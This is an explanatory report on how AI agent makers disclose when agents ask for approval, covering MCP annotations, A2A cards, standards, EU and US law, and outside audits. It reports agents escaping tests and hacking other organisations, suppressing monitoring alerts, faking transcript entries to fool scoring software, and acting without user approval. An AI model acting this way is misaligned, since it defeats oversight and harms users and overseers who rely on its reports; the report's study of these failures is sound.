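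MCP's hints describe payments poorly. The post advises developers to set destructiveHint to false for operations that only add something. A bank's developer could follow that advice and label a payment tool non-destructive, because each payment adds a line to the account's history and deletes nothing. Tools that send emails or share documents could be labeled the same way. These actions are sensitive because they are hard to undo, and MCP has no hint to indicate this.

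A label can also be false, since a malicious server could label a tool read-only and have it delete files. While the project was still discussing annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The project settled on calling every annotation a hint. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 28, 2026 specification, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The developer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, more directly tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

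Under the July specification, clients also "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the details of a call before sending it, and log tool use for audits. In a technical specification, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so a product that never asks for confirmation can still conform. The page doesn't list which operations are sensitive.

The 2026 revision did not change the four hints. Its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) covers connections, sign-in and error codes, among other things, but not annotations. Several proposals were still open in March, including one for hints about trust and sensitive data that GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote after finding gaps in their own products. A working group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic is considering them. Model Context Protocol's charter for the group lists six proposals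 and includes the question of whether some annotations should apply while a tool is running.

### Why a label is not a safety disclosure

An MCP label describes a tool, but users need to know what the agent will do with that tool. When a tool is labeled "destructive", one product may stop for approval, while another may pass the call to an automatic reviewer or run it without any check. Any program that connects to the server can read the label, but how the client responds to it may not be public.

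People rarely see the annotations. In March, the project acknowledged in a post that no MCP client showed them in approval requests or let users filter tools by them. GitHub's read-only mode came closest, and about 17% of users had turned it on.

The risk also depends on which tools an agent has together. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent that reads a mailbox, opens invoices from strangers and sends replies has all three. Its mail-search tool could be accurately labeled read-only and still help an attacker steal data, because another tool would send it. A safety disclosure would have to cover all the tools and what the product does when a user combines them.

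Annotations still have some value to a company that runs its own servers, because it knows whether to trust those servers and can use their annotations to block unapproved destructive tools. The project advises treating annotations as one input among several and relying on sandboxes or network controls for anything that needs a guarantee.

### The Agent2Agent card

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent pass a task to another that a different company may have built. An agent advertises itself with an agent card, a small file at a fixed web address that other programs read to determine whether to send it work. The AI Agent Index's cards share the name but serve a different purpose.

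The A2A agent card has 14 fields, eight of them required, according to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026). The required fields cover the agent's name, description, version, skills, technical capabilities, connection details, and accepted types of input and output. The optional ones include the provider, sign-in methods, a link to documentation and a digital signature. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists every field, and none is for approvals, spending limits or logs.

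The omission is deliberate. Under a principle called opaque execution, agents cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations", according to a copy of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. This protects trade secrets and lets very different systems work together, but nobody can use the card to learn how the other agent handles money.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent passes the plumber's invoice to another company's payment agent. The payment agent's card would show that it pays invoices and how to sign in. During the task, the payment agent could enter a state called "input required" and wait for an answer, as Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. The card would not show when it does this. The bookkeeping agent might also answer the question itself, without the account holder seeing it.

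The protocol allows a company to put its approval rules in the card's free-text description, behind the documentation link, or in an extension (a set of additional fields that developers define), but does not require any of these. A signature would not make the rules more reliable, because it only confirms who published the card and that nobody has altered it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims.

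The researchers checked 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 such cards public, though companies can also share cards privately or through registries. Only six agents in the AI Agent Index supported A2A, all of them enterprise platforms. The standard is becoming more established. Its developers froze version 1.0 on March 12, 2026, and on August 17 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

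### ISO, IEEE and NIST

International and government standards mostly concern how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, much as ISO 27001 does for information security. Mavračić summarises these requirements as procedures for analysing the context, planning operations and continuously evaluating performance. The standard therefore mainly requires a process and internal records showing that the organisation follows it. Its controls include event logs and information for users, but the organisation decides much of what these contain and does not have to publish its approval rules.

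The Index lists ISO/IEC 42001 among Claude Code's compliance claims. This is some evidence that Anthropic manages AI systematically, but it would not help a user predict whether Claude Code will ask before deleting a folder. Across the Index, 25 of 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard, while far fewer had published safety test results.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is more relevant to users. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for separate groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, level 1 calls for something like a manual, with examples of how the system should behave. Higher levels require the system to explain what it has just done, or what it would do in a given situation. Someone with an invoice agent could then ask what it would do if a supplier's account number changed.

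That would be very useful if the answer were accurate, but Muse's disputed explanation of how it read a user's messages shows why an agent's account of itself needs checking. IEEE 7001 also doesn't specify which level a particular product should reach, and it predates today's agents. Its first level for users calls for a document, but the document only has to reach users, not the public.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework sets out a process under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. In it, NIST encourages organisations to document the context in which they use AI and to monitor the results. HubSpot lists the framework among the security controls for its Breeze agents.

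NIST has started work specific to agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing them, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards and published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. The paper covers how an organisation can identify an agent, limit its access and record its actions. This work could eventually produce better records of who authorised a payment. But these early documents were consultations and plans, in which NIST did not ask companies to publish their confirmation policies.

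### The invoice, field by field

The table below shows how the four formats with structured fields for agents or their tools cover the main decisions in the invoice example. A model card has no dedicated field for any of these decisions. A system card could cover them all if the company chose to include them, and an audit card would cover only tests of them.

| Decision | AI Agent Index card | Policy Card | MCP annotations | A2A card |
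|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which mail and files the agent may read | Observation space | A rule for each resource | Whether a tool is read-only, but not how private the data is | None |
| Whether text in the invoice counts as an instruction | Guardrails, in general | None specific | A hint that content may come from outside | None |
| Whether the payment needs approval | User approval requirements | Allow, deny or require escalation | Hints that a client may use or ignore | None |
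| Whether an automatic reviewer can approve it | None specific | None specific | None | None |
| How long an approval lasts | Whether it covers later actions | Expiry date, for exceptions | None | None |
| What happens if the user doesn't answer | None | None specific | None | None |
| What record the agent leaves | Monitoring and traces | Logged events and how long to keep them | None | None |
| Which customers have a new default | None | Version number, for one deployment | None | None |

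No format in the table requires a company to publish any of these decisions. Researchers fill in the Index's cards, the Policy Card is a proposal, MCP's annotations are optional, and the required fields of an A2A card don't cover them.

Even the most detailed formats have no dedicated field for three of the decisions. One is whether an automatic reviewer can approve a payment in the user's place. A company could truthfully enter "payments need approval" on an agent card even if a second model gives that approval. Michael and Roesner suspected something similar when Claude created an email draft under the "Needs approval" setting. A separate field for who approves each action would remove the ambiguity.

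No standard calls for companies to explain what an agent does when nobody answers. Anthropic has explained this for scheduled tasks in Cowork, but OpenAI's appendix on dots doesn't cover it.

While a company is introducing a change gradually, different customers can have different defaults, but a card normally describes a product at one date. To be accurate for every customer, a published rule would need to state when it starts and which accounts it applies to.

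## What does the law require companies to disclose about their agents?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires a company to tell the public when its agent asks for approval. The EU comes closest, because OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code under which they confidentially give a regulator the system prompts of their most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish documents about catastrophic risks, but these don't include ordinary harms such as a payment to the wrong person. Consumer law covers such harms, but it mainly punishes companies for misleading people and seldom requires them to explain a product in detail.

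| Law | Who has the duty | What they disclose, and to whom | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the models | Technical documentation to the regulator on request; guidance to companies that build on the model; a summary of training data to the public | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most advanced models | Serious incidents to the regulator; also safety reports, if they signed the Code of Practice | August 2, 2025 |
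| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring | Instructions for use, to the organisations that use the system | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and model reports to the public; critical incidents to the state | January 1, 2026 |
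| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework to the public; critical incidents to the state | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

### What model developers owe the EU

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-6 Astra, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT Work, which combines a model with a harness and other software. Most approval rules are part of the system, but the documentation duties now in force apply mainly to the model.

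The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer to document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and to give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, on request. The developer must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training data. That summary does not show when an agent asks for permission before paying.

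The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the package for other companies, including acceptable use policies, file formats and how the model can interact with outside software. It does not list confirmation rules or instructions that the developer adds on its own servers.

A business customer could still argue that Article 53 covers some of these rules. For example, OpenAI's confirmation policy can override a bookkeeping company's own rule about small invoices, and the company would need to know this to understand the model's limitations. The argument is reasonable, but a developer could reply that lawmakers would have mentioned such policies in Annex XII if they had wanted them included. The duty to inform business customers is also subject to the protection of trade secrets.

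The AI Office can learn more than customers can. For the most advanced models, the documentation must describe, where applicable, how software components "build or feed into each other", according to a copy of Annex XI published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An automatic reviewer that checks a model's tool calls seems to be such a component, so the office could find out about a reviewer that users have never heard of. It would have to keep any trade secrets confidential.

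### The Code of Practice and the system prompt

Developers can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission explains that the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and that the last applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

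The transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form, which specifies whether each item is for the regulator or for companies building on the model. Most items are technical facts, such as the model's size, training data and the energy used in training, and a company could complete the whole form without mentioning approvals.

Under the safety and security chapter, signatories send the AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers. The report describes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and what it should refuse. It also includes the system prompt. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's confirmation policy in the system message, so the AI Office should receive at least one version of the policy text, which users can't read.

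A report organised by model may still omit the prompts for some products that use the model. OpenAI, for example, wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots. OpenAI can also rewrite a policy on its servers soon after sending the report. Signatories publish only a summary of their reports, and only where this helps to address systemic risks, so the public may never see the prompt.

Companies that don't sign the code must show the Commission in some other way that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so its documentation for the model behind Muse doesn't have to follow the same format.

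Even the strictest duties for models concern harm far larger than a mistaken payment. The European Union's *Article 55* requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. One agent paying the wrong account would not qualify, but a flaw that let a fraudster redirect payments from millions of agents at once might.

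### Instructions for high-risk systems

For high-risk AI systems, the Act will require something close to a published confirmation policy. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires suppliers to give the organisations that use these systems clear and complete instructions, covering accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. If a hiring agent needs a manager's approval before it rejects an applicant, that approval is an oversight measure, and the employer should find it in the instructions, though the applicant has no right to them under this article.

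A supplier would find it hard to present an automatic reviewer as human oversight, because no person makes the decision. It would have to explain what the manager can still see, stop or reverse. The European Commission's *Annex IV* would also require it to describe how the system interacts with other AI systems, in technical documentation meant for regulators rather than employers.

These rules are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless public authorities use it. Agents' prompts and defaults change every few weeks, so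 companies and regulators will probably disagree about which changes count as significant.

Most of the agents discussed so far would fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act lists particular uses as high-risk, and sorting a mailbox or paying a supplier isn't among them. The same agent could become high-risk if a company sold it to screen job applicants. The amended Act mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the organisations that certify high-risk systems.

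### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of overseeing most AI systems whose supplier also built the underlying model. These should include ChatGPT Work, dots and Claude Cowork. The AI Office can order a company to provide access to a system and explain how the system works. If a company defies a formal demand for information, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

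The AI Office can therefore ask how an agent's confirmation policy works, but there are few rules that an ordinary agent's policy could break. One rule that does apply requires certain AI systems to tell people when they are dealing with AI, as Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) explains. This disclosure could help a plumber who receives an email from someone's agent, but it would not show the agent's owner whether a second model had approved the email.

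When the AI Office decides that a company has broken the rules for AI systems, it must publish the main content of the decision and any penalty. The published decision might reveal a hidden reviewer, but only in a case about some other duty.

### The planned EU investigations

The first big test of these powers concerns incidents inside the companies, not in their products. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Both had disclosed that agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

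It sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and how the two AI companies have since changed their risk assessments.

The Act exempts research and testing carried out before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that it doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during the test phase but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

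The official's position has a practical weakness, because if the duties begin only when a model escapes, a company has no duty to prevent the first escape. The Commission has a better argument in the wording of Article 55, which covers risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

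The answer may differ between the models involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial model when it took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so an exemption for work before a model reaches the market doesn't seem to fit. The unreleased research model that drove most of the activity is a harder case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model used only inside a company can sometimes be exempt from the rules, but not if it poses systemic risk. OpenAI could reply that a model in a test environment isn't yet in use.

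If the Commission prevails, companies may have to document which safeguards were on during internal tests. If the Commission published those details, they would help readers interpret OpenAI's claim of a hundredfold drop in attacks. The requirement would not make OpenAI publish what a dot does before it sends an email.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model, and this report can be part of a system card. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if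 there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by a model, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or theft without human supervision, or evading its developer's control. An agent that sent $400 payments to the wrong account would have to do so more than 2.5 million times to pass the financial threshold, and even then the mistake probably would not count as theft.

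SB 53 would not cover a confirmation policy for payments, but it could cover an automatic reviewer that the company relies on to prevent a catastrophe. The framework that SB 53 requires must also address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight, so a developer that monitors its own coding agents with a second model has good reason to describe that model. But the law largely lets the company decide how much detail to give. A sentence about "automated monitoring" might be enough, and customers would not learn from it which actions the reviewer can approve.

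SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework. This is stronger than a duty to publish, because it lets the state enforce the published text. But the ban has the same narrow scope, so a false claim that an agent always asks before deleting a file would have to be challenged under another law.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach from January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. The shorter deadline could get information to the state much sooner after a serious attack, but it makes no difference to someone whose agent paid the wrong supplier.

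Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Starting in 2028, auditors will have to examine each company's claims, which neither California nor New York requires. If the audits follow the company's own safety framework, they will cover its policy on when agents ask for confirmation only if the framework relies on that policy.

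The laws deliberately focus on catastrophes. This keeps them short, limits them to a few rich companies, and targets harms that no refund could repair. But it leaves out the decisions that an agent's users encounter every day.

### When a claim about safeguards is deceptive

Consumer law does not require a minimum number of victims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they buy or do. California's Unfair Competition Law is at least as broad. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its language is intentionally sweeping so that it can cover new forms of deception, according to the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*. EU law similarly bans companies from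 leaving out material information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision.

Complete silence is usually the hardest to challenge, because a company that has published nothing about whether its agent asks before moving files has made no false claim on that point. An omission is much more likely to be deceptive when it turns something else the company said into a half-truth.

Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking, even though the chatbot's setting was "Needs approval". Most people would take that label to mean their own approval, and those who choose the setting presumably care who gives it. If an automatic reviewer gave the approval and Anthropic had not explained this, a regulator could plausibly argue that the label misled people. Anthropic could reply that a draft does little harm, and its current help page does explain how Auto mode treats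 the setting.

Meta's promise that Muse would check before sensitive actions such as sending an email is less clear-cut. Matt Robb, whose address Muse gave to a stranger, had chosen "always allow", so Meta could argue that he had waived the check. A regulator could answer that a reasonable person would not expect permission to answer buyers to include sharing a home address, and that Meta should have stated next to the button that it did.

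Occasional failures, such as Operator's unapproved purchase of eggs, don't automatically make a promise deceptive. What the company knew and how it described the safeguard matter more. OpenAI reported in its system cards how often its agents failed to ask for confirmation, but its help page for ChatGPT agent mentioned only that confirmations existed. The FTC generally expects a company to put an important qualification close to the claim, and few customers read a system card before they use an agent to shop.

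Unlike outside researchers, regulators can also demand internal records. They can subpoena records about a claim that no customer can check, such as Anthropic's statement that it scans all untrusted content for prompt injection.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI made misleading public statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it let agents access other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second alleges that unsafe testing was a public nuisance, which the state could prove without showing that OpenAI misled anyone.

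In the part of the lawsuit about deception, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive and says its lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of the violations.

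OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in. This response addresses the charge of secrecy after July better than it addresses the claim about earlier assurances. No court has ruled on either claim yet.

Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. These are cases in which OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents during tests, not 80 confirmed attacks. The suit also cites OpenAI's October report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer, although California also obtained information through an investigative subpoena.

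California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. None of the reported allegations concerns confirmation policies or automatic reviewers in products. But if California wins its deception claim, the same reasoning could apply to a company that promises its agent will ask for approval when the agent does not reliably do so.

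Other states have also invoked consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026 under its deceptive trade practices law and other laws, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on users and alleges that OpenAI falsely assured them it was safe, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that the Hugging Face break-in may have violated consumer protection and other laws, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

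### Should companies have to publish more?

One argument for a broader duty is that the present rules reward vagueness. A regulator can test the claim "our agent asks before every payment" much more easily than "you stay in control", so the more open company takes on extra legal risk. Requiring every company to publish its approval rules would remove that disadvantage. Consumer law is also usually enforced after the harm, whereas Robb needed to know what "always allow" covered before he clicked it.

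Companies object that mandatory disclosure is expensive, and the EU's experience partly supports them. Lawmakers delayed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. But those rules require risk management, record-keeping and, for some systems, outside certification. Publishing a list of actions that need approval would cost far less, since a company already has to decide which actions need approval to build the product. The larger expense would be keeping the list accurate across products, countries and gradual releases.

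The state laws apply only to large companies. Limiting a disclosure duty in the same way would protect start-ups, but it would not cover some of the agents with the least public safety information in the AI Agent Index, such as Manus. It seems better to require a short form from every seller of agents than a long one from a few companies.

Companies also warn that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help attackers. In December 2025, xAI challenged a California law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law is unconstitutional. An agent's approval rules are worth much less to a competitor than training data is. US courts also tend to accept requirements to state facts about a product more readily than requirements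 to give opinions about its risks.

Lawmakers already have ways to handle information that is dangerous to disclose. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow. A similar rule for agents could require a company to disclose that an automatic reviewer exists and which actions it may approve, while letting the company withhold the patterns the reviewer uses to detect attacks.

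A more serious objection is that companies change these settings quickly. Anthropic gave Claude Code users one week's notice before making Auto mode the default on several plans, and OpenAI can rewrite a confirmation policy at any time. A yearly document would often be out of date. SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish a significant change to their safety framework, which is too slow for a setting that can affect whether a payment goes through the next day.

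A better rule would require companies to publish a dated notice when a change takes effect, but only for changes in what the agent does without asking. Requiring approval or long advance notice could do harm, because companies sometimes need to fix a policy quickly, as OpenAI did with dots. Under a notice rule, a company could still make such a change the same day, and users would learn which actions now needed their approval.

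## How could an outsider check a company's account of its agent?

An outsider with an ordinary account can prove that an agent sometimes acts without asking for approval, but needs thousands of trials to show that this is rare. Outsiders can check the rules behind the behaviour only if the company gives them access. OpenAI gave outside researchers some of this access after the Hugging Face break-in, though it chose the dates they could investigate and could redact what they published. Neither that investigation nor the assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026 focuses on when a product asks for approval.

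### What a test can prove

One logged case, such as Claude's unapproved email draft, is enough to disprove a promise, but not to show how often the promise fails.

Estimating a rate takes many trials, even if the agent never fails. Suppose an agent fails to ask with probability p each time it should, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large p could be before such a clean run becomes implausible. With the usual threshold of 5%, the tester solves:

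(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

To support a claim that an agent fails to ask in less than 0.1% of cases, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the agent fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 trials.

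Published tests are often much smaller. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent passed all eight tests on tasks with a high risk of mistakenly sharing sensitive data. The agent also passed all ten manual tests of whether it would refuse to use highly sensitive personal data to make decisions about matters such as housing or credit. The table gives the upper bounds for these results and for the 17 cases in which dots stopped after the user withdrew permission. The bounds for the small tests come from the exact equation, because 3/n is too high when n is small.

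| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | ChatGPT agent, sharing sensitive data |
| 10 | 26% | ChatGPT agent, high-stakes decisions |
| 17 | 16% | Dots, withdrawn permission |
| 300 | 1% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

The true rates may be far lower than these bounds, but the tests are too small to show it.

Large tests can also mislead if the trials resemble one another. An agent that asks before buying the same shoes in 3,000 trials might still pay an invoice with a changed account number. OpenAI's simulated attacks on dots included roughly 16,700 malicious emails, and none succeeded. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.02%, but only for attacks like those OpenAI's system generated.

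A small failure rate can still affect many people. OpenAI's system card reported that ChatGPT agent's recall for high-stakes communications was 99.9%. If that rate held in ordinary use, about 1,000 of every million messages that required confirmation would go out without it. Most of those would probably be messages the user wanted to send. Someone whose agent sent ten messages a week that required confirmation would encounter a failure about once every two years, so few customers would notice a pattern, but the company could find it by counting cases in its logs.

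### Why old results expire

The calculation also assumes the agent stays the same throughout the test. Michael and Roesner used Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini for their walkthroughs in May and June 2026. Within months, OpenAI had moved its agents to the GPT-6 family.

Smaller changes cause the same problem. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 trials a month for three months and finds no failures, but the company rewrites the confirmation policy at the start of each month. Each month's result is evidence only that the failure rate under that month's policy is below 0.3%. The tester could combine the results only by assuming that the rewrites made no difference, which is one of the things the tester needs to find out. A setting on the company's servers may also give the tester's account a different default from a customer's.

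Besides recording the version and settings, testers can repeat a fixed set of trials. A weekly run of 100 trials would almost certainly catch a rise in the failure rate to 5%, but it would miss a rise to 0.5% more often than not.

### What each kind of access adds

More access lets an outsider move from observing behaviour to checking the company's explanation for it.

| Access | What an outsider can check | What remains out of reach |
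|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether the agent asks in situations the tester can create | The rules, and failures affecting other customers |
| Logs | Which tools the agent called, and sometimes whether the software required approval | Why the software did or didn't require it |
| System prompt and configuration | The wording of the rules, and which reviewer and settings were on | How reliably the agent follows the rules |
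| Staff and internal records | What happened across many runs, and how the company selected its evidence | Anything the company declines to hand over |

Some evaluations fall between these levels. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model called "railfree", a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. This was far more access than a customer gets. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for any changes.

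### METR's six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in went further. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, agreed with OpenAI on July 29 to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice, for six days in total. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

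The extra visits changed the findings. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts of agents' runs and soon added about 200 more. The researchers doubted that the set was complete, so they randomly sampled messages from the board the agents had used to communicate and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity.

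OpenAI then provided a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and found the likely source of six more. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, one miss in 100 supports the conclusion that agents in the set produced at least 95% of the messages. The researchers' own estimate is close to this, at well over 95%.

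This check was possible because the message board was a separate record from the transcripts. An auditor could do something similar with an email agent by comparing the messages in consenting users' sent folders with the approvals in the company's logs. Each message without a matching approval would be either a failure or one that the rules allowed without approval.

The researchers discovered only with the larger set that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then waited, but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" immediately. The fakes they found were all small, obvious experiments intended to fool the software that scored the agents' hacking exercises, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. A log is therefore much stronger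 evidence if the agent cannot reach the software that records it.

Access to staff helped too. The researchers spoke in some depth with nine people at OpenAI, partly to learn how the company had selected the data.

### What METR could not check

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The investigation therefore excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the newspaper that the later break-in was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was.

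The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so their work does not confirm OpenAI's whole account. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

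The researchers could not query the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either. The outside researchers also had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching its systems themselves.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts. The published report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers learn whether the researchers think a redaction matters. The researchers also disclose that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

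Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have detected one.

Six more months might have solved some of these problems, but more time alone would not have widened the scope. The day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. It calls on companies to log them systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The proposal includes questions about how the behaviour arose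 in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, both of which the agreement with OpenAI left out.

### Assessors inside the company

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Depending on the project, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, and talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

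These projects could test claims that no customer can check. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. But as ITPro describes them, none of the projects covers whether ChatGPT or a dot asks before sending a message.

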